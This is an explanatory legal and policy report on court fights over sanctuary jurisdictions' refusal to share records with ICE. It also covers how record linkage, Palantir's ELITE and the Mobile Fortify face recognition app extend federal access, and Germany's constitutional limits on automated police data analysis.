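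The judges reasoned that Congress had only protected employees who wanted to share information and had not forced anyone to act. They said states had no "untrammeled right to forbid all voluntary cooperation" with a federal program. They left open whether a general privacy rule, one not aimed at immigration, might be upheld. The city adopted such a rule in 2003.

*Murphy* badly weakened this reasoning, because the Second Circuit had relied on the difference between ordering a state to act and forbidding it to act. In 2021 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, applied *Murphy* to a dispute between that state and two of its counties. It held that the two statutes could not override New Jersey's limits on helping ICE, because the statutes regulate only governments.

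Other judges have avoided the constitutional question by reading Section 1373 narrowly. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, did so in 2019 when it rejected most of a federal challenge to California's sanctuary laws. It agreed with sanctuary jurisdictions that "immigration status" means only a person's legal classification.

The Justice Department still argues for a broader reading but has had trouble saying how broad. In its suit against Boston, it argued in its brief that the statute covers the facts an official needs to work out someone's status, then argued at the hearing that it covers everything pertinent to status. Judge Leo Sorokin (2026) rejected both versions in *Order on Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, writing that names, addresses and release dates fall "squarely outside the ambit" of the law.

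In one respect, that result helps states more than a constitutional ruling would, because a judge reluctant to strike down acts of Congress can still accept it. But Congress could undo it more easily, by adding addresses and release dates to the statute, and the constitutional question would then return.

### The suits of 2025 and 2026

The courts decided the Boston and New York City cases mainly on standing, the rule that a plaintiff must have an injury that the court's judgment could fix.

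Boston's police honored all nine detainers they received in 2015 and have honored none since, citing a city ordinance called the Boston Trust Act. The Justice Department asked Judge Sorokin to block the ordinance. But the highest court in Massachusetts had ruled in 2017 that state law gives police no power to hold someone on a detainer alone, so Boston's police could not do it even without the ordinance. Sorokin dismissed the case on May 28, 2026, noting that the state legislature or Congress might be able to change the situation but he could not.

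The government also claimed that the mere existence of the ordinance injured it. Under questioning, its lawyers agreed that this theory would let the government sue over a city council resolution with no legal force. They argued for the first time at the hearing that detainers are mandatory, although their brief and ICE's website both described them as requests.

Sorokin found no legal problem with the ordinance's limits on sharing information. The ordinance bars employees from giving ICE personal details and release dates, but its savings clause states that it does not stop anyone from complying with Section 1373. Other cities can easily copy that clause.

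#### New York City

In July 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) accused New York City of having "long been at the vanguard of interfering" with immigration enforcement. Its suit claimed that several city laws and a police order conflicted with immigration law and discriminated against federal officers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. City of New York*.

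Judge Ramon Reyes dismissed the case for much the same reasons as Sorokin. State law already stops the police from holding immigrants at ICE's request, so striking down the city's version would change nothing. Reyes also found that no federal law requires the city to share release dates or other custody information, according to KSL's *US judge tosses Trump administration lawsuit over New York City 'sanctuary' laws*. The city's rules still let employees disclose citizenship and legal status, so they did not cause the harm the government alleged.

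Reyes could have stopped there. He went on to rule that the government would lose even if it had standing, and that Sections 1373 and 1644 violate the Tenth Amendment because they take away the city's control of its own staff and resources. The Justice Department had insisted that it was only removing obstacles and did not want to compel anyone. Somin (2026), in *Trump Loses Another Sanctuary City Case*, quotes Reyes's answer that this was "a backdoor around the Tenth Amendment". If the city could not tell its employees how to spend their working time, he reasoned, its resources would go to immigration enforcement whether it agreed or not. (Ilya Somin is a law professor who defends sanctuary policies.)

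This part of the ruling is bolder than the rest and easier to attack on appeal. Reyes's court sits under the Second Circuit, which upheld the same two statutes in 1999. He presumably thought *Murphy* had superseded that decision, and he may well be right, but a higher court could reverse him on this point without disturbing the city's victory on standing.

The Justice Department's distinction between compelling help and lifting a ban on it has some force when an employee wants to talk to ICE. It has much less in a dispute over a database, because overriding the state's choice of setting means directing the state's equipment.

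#### The states' own laws

A city can win on standing when its state already forbids what the city refuses to do. States don't have that defense, so judges have had to decide whether the states' refusals are lawful.

| Place sued | Ruling | Main reason the suit failed |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Cook County and Chicago | July 2025 | Federal law allows cooperation but does not require it |
| New York State, over arrests at courthouses | November 2025 | Congress may not conscript state officials |
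| Colorado and Denver | March 2026 | Opening Denver's jails to ICE would be compelled help |
| Boston | May 2026 | No standing |
| Minnesota | July 2026 | The policies do not regulate or thwart federal enforcement |
| Rochester, New York | September 2026 | Section 1373 regulates only governments, so it cannot override city law |
| New York City | October 2026 | No standing, and the Tenth Amendment in any case |

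The Illinois ruling came first, and later judges have relied on it. Judge Lindsay Jenkins found that immigration law makes state cooperation optional and that requiring it would be commandeering, according to the Immigrant Legal Resource Center's summary. The federal government also argued that the Illinois laws discriminate by singling out immigration officers. Jenkins answered that no one else enforces civil immigration law, so there was no one to compare them with, according to Jhaveri, Price and Arun (2025), in *United States v. State of Illinois*. Accepting the claim, Jenkins wrote, would allow an "end-run around the Tenth Amendment", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Chicago Wins Dismissal of Trump Suit Over Sanctuary City Policy* (2025). If ICE wanted to force cooperation, it could get a criminal warrant, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

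In the New York courthouse case, Judge Mae D'Agostino wrote that the Tenth Amendment "prohibits Congress from conscripting state and local officials and resources", Newsday reported. Read literally, "resources" would include computers and files. But the case was about arrests in and around courthouses, and D'Agostino did not need to decide how broadly the term applies.

The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, heard the government's appeal on October 29, 2026. Justice Department lawyer Michael Talent made the same argument as New York's sheriffs, that agents kept out of jails have to make more dangerous arrests on the street. According to WTTW News' *Judges Weigh Trump Appeal* (2026), Judge Rebecca Taibleson replied that Congress had been "a little bit cute or cagey" about what states must do, and had "clearly stopped short of requiring" them to hand over people or information. She added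 that it was "a bit much" to ask judges to turn that ambiguity into a mandate. The panel did not rule that day, and judges' questions at a hearing don't always predict the result.

The next day the government appealed the Rochester ruling to the Second Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. The City of Rochester*. This may be the more important case for records because Judge Frank Geraci held that Sections 1373 and 1644 cannot override any local law, while the Second Circuit upheld both sections in 1999.

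#### Refusing help and regulating federal officers

Courts have been much less willing to let states tell federal officers what to do. In November 2026, courts upheld injunctions against Virginia and Connecticut laws that set rules for federal officers, including on masks and identification, according to *Courts Uphold Injunctions Against Virginia, Connecticut Laws Targeting ICE* (Chastain, 2026), from a conservative legal blog.

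New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, barred immigration officers from the nonpublic parts of state property unless they had a court order or met another narrow exception. A federal judge upheld the ban, as Somin (2026) reports in *Trump Loses Two More Sanctuary City Cases*. The ban limits where officers can go, but only on the state's own property. The same article describes a rare win for the administration in a case under the Contracts Clause, which restricts state laws that impair existing contracts.

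The New Jersey ruling is consistent with Judge Nardacci's decision on New York's Green Light Law. The mask rulings could be a problem for that law's rules on what recipients do with the records.

### What can the federal government get by paying?

Two Supreme Court decisions show how far Congress can go in attaching conditions to grants. In 1987 the Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. In 2012 it stopped Congress from threatening to withhold all of a state's Medicaid money if the state refused to expand the program. The Court compared that threat to a gun to the head, because a state could have lost more than 10 percent of its budget.

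Courts did not need to reach that question for most of the Trump administration's conditions, because Congress had not written them. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *POTUS issues executive order* reports that in February 2025 Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, told DHS to stop funding sanctuary jurisdictions, a category that included places that did not comply with Section 1373. Illinois and other states sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the administration could not deny them disaster relief. Another judge had already blocked the Transportation Department's demand for cooperation with ICE in the states that sued over it, finding no plausible link between deportation and highways. Somin writes that courts in these cases have ruled that the executive branch may not add conditions that Congress did not authorize, and that some have also found the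 conditions coercive.

The Second Circuit is again the exception. During the first Trump administration, the Justice Department required cities that wanted federal police grants to comply with Section 1373. The grant law requires applicants to certify that they will follow "all other applicable Federal laws", and in 2020 the Second Circuit counted Section 1373 among them. It found no commandeering because New York could refuse the grant. Fishman cites the decision as evidence that the statute is constitutional in at least one use. Four other appeals courts rejected some or all of the administration's grant conditions. The Biden administration dropped the conditions before the Supreme Court could resolve the disagreement.

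These rulings limit presidents much more than they limit Congress. Suppose Congress passed a law that withheld 5 percent of a state's highway money unless its DMV answered ICE's queries. The condition would be clear, and the sum would probably be too small to count as coercion. States could argue that deportation has nothing to do with roads, but courts have seldom struck down a condition for that reason alone. Congress has already tied highway money to use of the commercial drivers' index, though it would still need the votes to pass a law like this one.

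### Where the protection ends

#### Subpoenas

On November 6, 2026, three weeks after Reyes ruled for New York City in Brooklyn, Judge Lewis Kaplan in Manhattan ordered the city to give ICE the names and birthdays of some of the men living in a Bronx shelter, along with other records that would help identify them. Kaplan found that the city had not shown that producing the list would be "unduly burdensome", so the court had "no choice" but to enforce the subpoena (Higgins 2026, *Federal judge rules Mamdani administration must give ICE names*).

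The shelter, on Bruckner Boulevard, sleeps more than 2,000 people. ICE had sent the city four subpoenas for shelter residents' information since August 2025, and the city had fought them, calling one a "fishing expedition". ICE had asked for every resident's name, but under the ruling a special master, an outsider who carries out a task for the court, will identify only those with "serious criminal histories".

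Murad Awawdeh, who leads the New York Immigration Coalition, urged an appeal and said city law prohibits giving ICE this data. But a valid federal court order overrides a city law, so an appeal would have to challenge the subpoena itself.

A subpoena probably does not violate the anti-commandeering rule because it does not single out governments. Immigration officers may subpoena records from a hotel or an employer, and a city that runs a shelter holds similar records. This resembles *Condon*, where the Court upheld a law that covered both states and companies. However, ICE cannot enforce its own subpoena. It has to persuade a court that it has a legitimate purpose and that the records are relevant to it.

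Subpoenas are a poor substitute for a computer connection to records. ICE spent more than a year getting part of one shelter's list, and an officer who wants to know who owns the car ahead cannot wait for a subpoena.

Subpoenas may work better for whole databases. Judges ask how much work a subpoena would cause, and a state can export millions of rows about as easily as a thousand. That test was built around paper files, and it protects states less as their computers improve. States would have to argue relevance instead, asking why ICE needs records on millions of people it has no reason to investigate. DHS's subpoena for the commercial drivers' index could test that argument, but the Virginia judge has not yet had to decide it.

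#### Copies that somebody else holds

The anti-commandeering rule bars the federal government from ordering states to carry out its policies. CMS does not order any state to do anything when it gives ICE a Medicaid file, so the judge in that case relied on other laws.

The rule also does not protect private companies and nonprofits. A federal agency can subpoena Flock or a data broker, or buy what the broker sells. In the drivers' index case, the states had to rely mostly on federal statutes.

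A state might respond by forbidding companies to deal with ICE, but appeals courts have rejected similar laws on immigration detention. The Ninth Circuit ruled against California's ban on privately run detention centers in 2022, and the Third Circuit ruled against New Jersey's in 2025. Both courts saw the bans as interference with the federal government's own operations. A law that stopped data brokers from selling to ICE could fail for the same reason.

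Contract limits like those Washington puts on its data brokers are safer because the state is setting terms for its own property, as New Jersey did with its buildings.

#### Officers who want to help

Congress allows 287(g) agreements only "to the extent consistent with State and local law", so a state may forbid its sheriffs to sign them. In the Third Circuit's 2021 case, two New Jersey counties wanted to keep working with ICE after the state's attorney general had told them to stop, and they lost. The Constitution protects states from Congress but gives counties almost no protection from their own state.

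Florida and Texas benefit from the same principle when they require local police to sign. A sheriff who objects has no Tenth Amendment claim against the governor.

An officer who quietly helps ICE is harder for a court to deal with. If a Washington detective runs a plate for a friend at ICE, no judge has ordered or forbidden the search, and the state has to discover it and punish the detective. If the narrow reading of Section 1373 is right, the law would not protect a detective who passed on Elena's address.

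### What a Supreme Court ruling would settle

The Illinois and Rochester appeals could both end up at the Supreme Court, and the justices would have several ways to decide them.

The courts could adopt the narrow reading of Section 1373 and leave the broader question until Congress rewrote the statute. States would then know that current law allows them to withhold addresses, photographs and release dates.

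Courts could strike down Section 1373 under *Murphy*. States could then stop their employees from sharing even a person's immigration status. This would change little for driver records, since a DMV often doesn't have that information. It would matter more for jails and benefit offices, which ask about status or learn it in other ways.

The Supreme Court could instead answer the question *Printz* left open and hold that requiring states to provide information is not commandeering. That would be the most serious loss for supporters of state control, and it would reach well beyond immigration. A future Congress could demand gun permit files from Texas as easily as driver files from New York. The severity of the loss would depend partly on whether the Court allowed only reports on named people or also a permanent connection to a state's computers, and on whether the law had to cover private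 record holders too.

Even then, ICE would not automatically regain its Nlets access. No federal statute now requires a state to answer ICE's queries, and Congress would have to pass one.

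## How much of the change is due to AI?

AI has so far caused less of the change than the public argument suggests. Ordinary links between databases carried most of the disputed state records to federal agencies. Secure Communities sent jail fingerprints to DHS without modern AI, and an Nlets plate search is a simple lookup. AI has added the most where an officer starts with an image instead of a name. Camera software reads the plates of passing cars, and face recognition can suggest a name for a stranger on the sidewalk.

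People who blame AI argue that software can now rebuild from other sources whatever a state withholds, so a refusal no longer protects anyone. People who blame the links between government data systems answer that states left those links open, and that closing them would do more than any rule about AI. Each argument is partly right. Matching records from other sources often makes it easy to work around a refusal, but the method is more than 50 years old.

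### How two records become one

The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard theory of record linkage in 1969. It is used to judge whether records in two files describe the same person when the files have no ID number in common.

Suppose ICE has Elena's visa file and obtains a state list of 10 million people that includes her. If an analyst picks one record from the list at random, the odds that it is hers are about 1 in 10 million. The analyst then compares that record with her visa file field by field. Each field that agrees multiplies the odds by how often that field agrees when both records belong to one person, divided by how often it agrees by chance when they don't.

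For example, two records of the same person might show the same name 95 percent of the time, allowing for misspellings and marriages. If one stranger in 1,000 shares Elena's name, a match multiplies the odds that both records are hers by 950, which is 0.95 divided by 0.001. Birth dates might match 97 percent of the time for the same person and once in 25,000 for strangers, which gives a multiplier of 24,250. Postal codes match less reliably because people move. If they match 80 percent of the time for the same person and once in 10,000 for strangers, the multiplier is 8,000.

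| Fields that agree | Multiplier for the new field | Odds that both records are Elena's | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None compared yet | | 1 to 10,000,000 | 0.00001% |
| Name | 950 | 1 to about 10,500 | About 0.01% |
| Name and birth date | 24,250 | 2.3 to 1 | About 70% |
| Name, birth date and postal code | 8,000 | About 18,400 to 1 | Above 99.99% |

Counting people gives the same result. About 10,000 people on the list share Elena's name, but the expected number of strangers who share both her name and her birth date is 0.4. Matching on two fields leaves a real chance of picking the wrong woman, and adding a third nearly removes it. An ordinary database program can match millions of people this way, and none of the three fields is secret.

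The multiplication is valid only if the fields are independent, meaning that two different people who match on one field are no more likely than any other two people to match on the next. This is often untrue. A father and son can share a name and an address, and twins share a birth date and often a home. Officials have also recorded January 1 as the birth date of many refugees whose papers gave none, and refugees from one country often settle in the same neighborhoods.

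If strangers who share Elena's name and birth date also share her postal code one time in 100, not one in 10,000, the last multiplier falls from 8,000 to 80 and the final odds fall to about 184 to 1. Although those odds still look close to certain, about 5,400 of every million such links would join the wrong people, compared with 54 if the fields were independent. The score would be the same in both cases unless someone had checked which links were correct.

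Machine learning can improve on this by estimating the multipliers from data and by recognizing different spellings of the same name transliterated from Arabic or Russian. These gains matter for hard cases, but the analyst hardly needs statistics when both files contain a Social Security number, a license number or fingerprints.

### What one refusal removes

Once ICE has linked Elena's records, it wants a current address. Suppose it has five sources, such as a driver file, a Medicaid file, a broker's file, a tax record and a court record, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of listing her current address. The chance that all five are out of date is one-half multiplied by itself five times, or about 3 percent, so there is about a 97 percent chance that at least one is right. If the state closes its driver file to ICE, that chance falls only to about 94 percent.

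This is the best argument that a lone refusal accomplishes little. But by the same calculation, each additional refusal accomplishes more than the one before. Going from three sources to two lowers the chance from about 88 percent to 75, while going from one to none lowers it from 50 percent to zero. A state that closes its files while brokers and federal agencies keep theirs open benefits least.

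The 97 percent figure also overstates what ICE would know. It is the chance that at least one of the collected addresses is good, and an officer still has to choose among several conflicting ones. Software that ranks addresses by how recent and reliable they are can help, whether or not it uses AI.

The sources aren't independent either. Brokers buy records from state DMVs, so a broker's address may be a copy of the state's. If all four other sources copied the driver file, all five would be right or wrong together. ICE would have a good address 50 percent of the time, and closing the driver file would gradually make the other four out of date as people moved. Five matching addresses would also look like strong confirmation but be only one piece of evidence. The real sources probably fall between full independence and full copying, so the 3-point loss is a low estimate of the effect of a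 refusal.

Washington State shows how immigration agencies could replace one source of records with another before they had AI tools for it. The state's licensing department began demanding more specific reasons for photo requests in early 2017, after the governor's order on immigration. American Dragnet reports that a department employee told a Border Patrol agent that March that the State Patrol's system could return a driver's photo directly. DHS searches through that system rose from about 394,000 in 2016 to 1.13 million in 2019. The report concludes that ICE moves to another source when one is cut off.

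The rise in DHS queries is weaker evidence for this than it seems. ICE sent only about 68,000 of the nearly 1.4 million DHS queries in fiscal 2019, so other DHS agencies accounted for most of the traffic. The rise also began in 2017, before the state closed ICE's accounts on the licensing department's system. Still, ICE's 68,000 queries could have replaced the roughly 50,000 searches a year that its deportation branch had run on that system.

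#### Records with no substitute

Some state files hold information that ICE cannot easily get elsewhere. One example is the name of a car's current owner when an agent needs to look it up by license plate within seconds, since a data broker's copy may predate the car's last sale. License photographs are another, because federal law restricts their release to private companies more tightly than the release of addresses.

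Licensing records can also contain details that agents use to judge a person's immigration status. Baltazar Aburto Gutierrez had lived in Pacific County, Washington, for 15 years when ICE agents asked the licensing department about him and prepared to arrest him. American Dragnet reports that they suspected he was undocumented partly because he had applied for his license with a Mexican birth certificate. A broker might have sold ICE his address, but probably not the birth certificate.

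The averages also don't show the effect on people who appear in very few files. Someone who crossed the border without meeting an officer, rents a room for cash and has no credit card may have given an address only to the DMV. Closing the driver file could lower ICE's chances of finding that person from 50 percent to zero. It does much less for Elena, whose visa application gave DHS her name, photograph and fingerprints years ago.

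### What ICE's software adds

Palantir has worked with ICE since 2014 and won a contract for almost $30 million in April 2025 to build ImmigrationOS, according to TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*. The contract covered choosing whom to target, tracking people who leave on their own and managing the steps of a deportation. Palantir also runs ICE's older case management system. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) found that public documents do not make clear whether ELITE, the map of possible targets, is part of the ImmigrationOS contract or a separate product.

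The two explanations of the change overlap most directly in ELITE. In sworn testimony in an Oregon case, an ICE official compared it to Google Maps and said agents would choose a denser area over a house with a single pin. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes the official as saying that if the likelihood that the person lived at the house was "like 10 percent", "you're not going to go there". Skinner, a critic of the system, also quotes a line from the user guide about groups of "pre-defined aliens specifically targeted by Leadership for action".

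According to the DHS inventory, ELITE has been in use since June 2025, and its AI only extracts addresses for officers to check. DHS therefore decided that ELITE was not "high-impact", the category of AI that requires testing and other safeguards. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) explains that law enforcement AI is presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can remove a tool from the category if its output is not a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people. DHS did this for 46 of its AI uses, many of them at ICE and CBP.

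Both accounts could be true if the map and the address score, which influence where agents go, are ordinary software. In that case, rules written for AI would not cover the more consequential part of the tool. An agency could use a weighted average to choose which neighborhoods to raid without triggering any AI safeguard.

Without the language models, ICE would lose addresses buried in rap sheets, or its staff would have to type them in. It would still have recent addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services, which 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* lists among the tool's sources, including those of people who may have no criminal record. ICE has those addresses because of a federal decision to share data, and it has given Palantir Medicaid data that a judge had put off limits.

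Automation does increase what a given number of officers can do. 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones* reports that a senior ICE official told a trade show in May 2026 that Palantir's systems effectively put a list of 20 million people on agents' phones. If looking up each person by hand took five minutes, going through that list once would take about 1.7 million hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work for each of ICE's 11,600 deportation officers. They would then have to start again, because people move. The time saved comes mostly from having the files in one place.

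More people can also access the files. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said ELITE comes standard on every deportation officer's phone. One of them said new hires could use it before passing a full background check. Loftus also reported that DHS never published the legally required privacy assessment. DHS and Palantir did not respond to Loftus's questions.

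*ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes Maine court records that show how CBP can use ICE's data on a person when it screens travelers. ICE also uses language models for office work, including one that summarizes tips from the public so that staff can find urgent ones sooner, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*.

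EFF warned in 2025 that the administration was building a single "AI-driven interface" to all government data, and it treats ELITE as the first evidence of this. But its main objection is to pooling data for new purposes, which would apply without AI, even to paper records.

#### Legal limits on the tool

Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues suggest that ELITE may violate the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, a 1988 law on comparing records from different agencies. The law requires that the agencies have a written agreement, and that people get notice and a chance to correct the information before an agency acts against them. The researchers found no public sign that ELITE meets either requirement, but concede that the law may not cover it.

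The act probably doesn't cover a program that uses benefit records to find people to arrest. It mainly covers comparisons that check whether someone qualifies for benefits or owes the government money, and because it is part of the Privacy Act, it protects only citizens and permanent residents. Congress wrote it to protect benefit recipients from computer errors and did not provide for this use of their records.

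A court can limit arrests without deciding what the software did. In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai barred immigration agents in Oregon from arresting people without a warrant unless they had individual grounds to think the person would escape before they could get one. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* shows that he also required the government to report on such arrests every 30 days, and that the government appealed in April. The rule applies whether agents found the person through a neighbor's tip, a license plate search or a pin on ELITE's map.

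### From a face to a name

The face recognition app Mobile Fortify lets an agent look someone up by pointing a phone at them, whereas a database link alone requires a name, number or plate to start from. According to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, the app can return the person's name, birth date and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation.

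The photographs come largely from federal files. Reason described an internal ICE email that named two CBP sources, one containing photographs of people entering the country and the other containing information about searches and seizures. The user manuals that 404 Media saw also mention State Department and state law enforcement databases.

States used to have more control over these searches. From 2015 on, ICE requested face recognition searches of driver's license photographs in at least 14 states, and American Dragnet estimated that these covered about one in three adults. A state employee usually had to run the search, and six of those states later banned such searches for civil immigration cases. With Mobile Fortify, an agent can search without a state employee, so a state ban no longer prevents the agent from identifying Elena by her face. A ban may still protect someone who never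 had a visa and never met a border officer.

ICE has other sources of face photographs. In September 2025 it signed a contract with Clearview AI, which collects photographs from the internet, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

#### Expected false matches

A face recognition system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above some threshold. The false match rate is the chance that photographs of two different people score above it. Multiplying that rate by the number of photographs searched gives the expected number of strangers who match.

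| False match rate | Search of 200 million photographs | Search of 1.2 billion photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 200 false matches | 1,200 |
| 1 in 100 million | 2 | 12 |

One in a million is a common benchmark for comparing a traveler with a single passport photograph, where it works very well. The same rate is useless for finding one person among 200 million. (The larger figure is Bloomberg's 2026 count of the images in the databases behind the app.)

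The calculation assumes that every comparison has the same risk of error, but errors are more common between people who resemble one another, such as relatives or people of the same sex, age and ancestry. An app that shows only the closest match will also do better than the table's estimates when the right person is in the database, because that person will usually score highest.

The danger is greatest for someone with no photograph in the database, such as a citizen who has never traveled abroad, because any match for that person is wrong. Even at one error in 100 million, a search would produce an average of two false matches, which means about an 86 percent chance of at least one. To bring that chance below 1 percent, the false match rate would have to be about 1 in 20 billion. An operator can lower the rate by requiring a closer resemblance, but the app will then miss more people who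 are in the database, especially in blurry photographs taken on the street at night.

#### Errors, safeguards and bans

Neither ICE nor CBP appears to have published an error rate for ICE's facial recognition app in street use, so the evidence consists of individual cases. A CBP official testified that the app gave two different names, both wrong, for a woman agents had detained in a raid, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. ICE has nonetheless called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status, while DHS states in its inventory only that the app returns "possible matches".

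*ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*, published by beSpacific, reports WIRED's finding that the app was not designed to identify people reliably in the street. It also cites an estimate that ICE had used the app more than 100,000 times. At 100,000 scans, a 1 percent error rate would mean 1,000 wrong names. Nobody outside the government can say whether the real figure is higher or lower.

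DHS rated Mobile Fortify as high-impact, but its January 2026 inventory, published eight months after ICE began using the app, listed testing, the impact assessment, user training and an appeals process as still in progress. White House rules required agencies to stop using any high-impact AI that lacked the minimum safeguards by April, FedScoop reported. ICE and CBP were still using the app in June, so either DHS had finished the work by then or the agencies kept using the app without all the required safeguards.

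*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE also plans to give a second face recognition app to local police, potentially in more than a thousand agencies. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told Cox that the system would keep people's data for 15 years. CBP released an app for local police in November 2025, but Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrant rights group, could not tell whether any department was using it.

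San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2019, and other cities have done the same, including Boston in 2020. These bans do not bind federal agents, who can still use Mobile Fortify in San Francisco. A law barring them from using it would probably fail for the same reason as the state rules on masks. The bans could matter more for the second app. Because 287(g) agreements are subject to state and local law, a state or city can probably keep its own officers from scanning faces for ICE.

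### Can anyone stop the sale of records?

Data brokers are the part of the system that states control least and that depends least on AI. Agents could link broker records to state files by hand. American Dragnet quotes a 2018 email in which an ICE agent, who had a person's cell phone number and results from CLEAR, a commercial database, asked Georgia's driver licensing agency whether it could find a matching driver's license.

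One remedy is to bar the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in April 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The bill might have done little in this dispute, because it mainly covered phone, internet and location data, and ICE doesn't need a warrant to learn an address from a public record. Montana passed a narrower law in 2025 that binds only its own agencies.

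Regulators could also restrict the brokers. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to treat many brokers like credit bureaus, which may sell reports only for listed purposes. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025. California lets residents ask all registered brokers at once to delete their data, and brokers had to start processing those requests in August 2026. But Elena would have to know that the service exists, and the law exempts much of the information that federal credit and financial privacy laws already cover. Those exempt records are a major source of addresses.

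Pressure on the original sellers has had some success. In 2021, after Senator Wyden intervened, a group of phone and utility companies agreed to stop a broker from selling their new customers' names and addresses. People usually give a utility company their new address within days of moving, so this may have removed one of the most up-to-date sources of addresses, though it didn't remove the addresses already sold.

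A state can do the same with its own records, since no law requires it to sell driver data to brokers for general resale. It would lose revenue, and it would still have to supply data to insurers and car makers for legitimate uses. But in the five-source calculation, a state that stops selling removes its driver file and weakens every broker file copied from it, which may matter more than blocking ICE's direct searches alone.

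### Germany's limits on automated analysis

Courts in the United States have mostly considered whether an agency may have a record, while Germany's highest court has considered what the police may do with records they already hold.

On February 16, 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down provisions in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police link separate databases and search them together (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023). Hesse's police used a Palantir platform called hessenDATA thousands of times a year. Hamburg's provision was void immediately, while Hesse had until the end of September to replace its own.

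German constitutional law gives people a right to decide how their personal data is used. The court held that automated analysis interferes with that right separately from the original collection of the data, because it can produce new knowledge and even something close to a full profile of a person. Limiting the purposes for which police may use records might therefore not be enough, since police could use every record for a permitted purpose and still learn something that none of the records contained.

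The court did not forbid such analysis. It accepted that police face growing amounts of data and that software can find signs of serious crime that officers would miss. But it required stricter justification for more severe intrusions. Severity depends on how much data the software uses, whose data it is, what the software may do with it, and how likely and how traceable its errors are.

- For the most intrusive analysis, police need an identifiable danger to something as important as life, limb or liberty.
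- For less intrusive analysis, preventing crimes of considerable weight can be enough if there is an identifiable danger.
- If the law limits the data and methods so tightly that software finds only what officers could realistically have found more slowly, purpose limitation alone may be enough.

The last rule is useful in the dispute over AI because it depends on what an agency learns, not which technology it uses. Looking up the owner of one car would easily meet the rule. A map that ranks neighborhoods by the number of deportable people would probably fail it, even if the ranking were simple arithmetic, because no officer could realistically assemble the map by hand.

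The court also judged the laws by what they allowed, not by what the software could do in 2023. Hesse could not defend a broad law by pointing out that its police used no self-learning systems. Under that approach, an American agency's assurance that its language model only extracts addresses would carry little weight if the law did not stop the agency from using the model for other tasks.

#### What followed

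German police continued to use the software after the ruling. A Bundestag paper lists Palantir systems in use by police in Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria. Lawmakers rewrote their statutes in response to the ruling. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach, 2026) reported plans to authorize automated analysis for the federal criminal police and the Federal Police too.

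The civil liberties group GFF, which organized the original case, argues that the new laws still fall short. According to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, Hesse left essential rules to the police, and Bavaria's police used their system for at least a year without a legal basis. GFF filed new complaints against Hesse in 2024 and Bavaria in 2025. It also challenged North Rhine-Westphalia's law, but the state amended the law extensively in late 2025, and in February 2026 the court declined to hear the complaint.

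German scholars, like Americans, now argue about whether the harm comes from analyzing the data or from pooling them. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, think legislators have made surprisingly little use of the simplest control the court offered them, limiting the data that go in. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, goes further. He points out that police merge the records of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into one permanent pool before they run any analysis. He considers the pool itself a serious intrusion, and the laws that allow it unconstitutional because they set no time limits and no threshold for adding someone's data.

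Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, add that slow procedures between offices limit power, and that efficient software can remove those procedures. Washington's move from emailed records to automatic queries fits this argument, since it took a person out of the process without any AI.

The court has not yet ruled on these arguments. In March 2026 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, submitted a statement in the new Hesse case. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026) addresses the law's vague wording, outside data sources and whether anyone can audit the results. A decision on Hesse or Bavaria could settle whether a state may keep the merged data pool if it restricts searches, or must also limit the pool.

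## Do records stay out of reach if they are not kept, or are locked locally?

Records that a government never collected or has destroyed stay out of reach. If only the local agency holds the key to an encrypted file, nobody can get the contents from the company that stores it, but a court can still order the agency to unlock it.

Query blocks and vendor settings work only if people respect them, and agents have already got around some by borrowing another agency's code or typing a vague reason. To rely less on trust, a government can decline to keep the record, encrypt it with a local key, store it in its own compartment of a shared system, or use cryptography to compare two lists without revealing them. Some police already use short retention limits and compartments. Local keys are rare for license plate data, and cryptographic matching of state records with ICE's is only an idea.

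### New York City's ID cards

In 2014 New York City created IDNYC, an identity card for residents over 14 regardless of immigration status. City staff scanned the documents applicants brought, such as passports and leases. A file of foreign passports with New York addresses would give ICE a long list of leads, although a foreign passport does not prove that its owner is in the country unlawfully.

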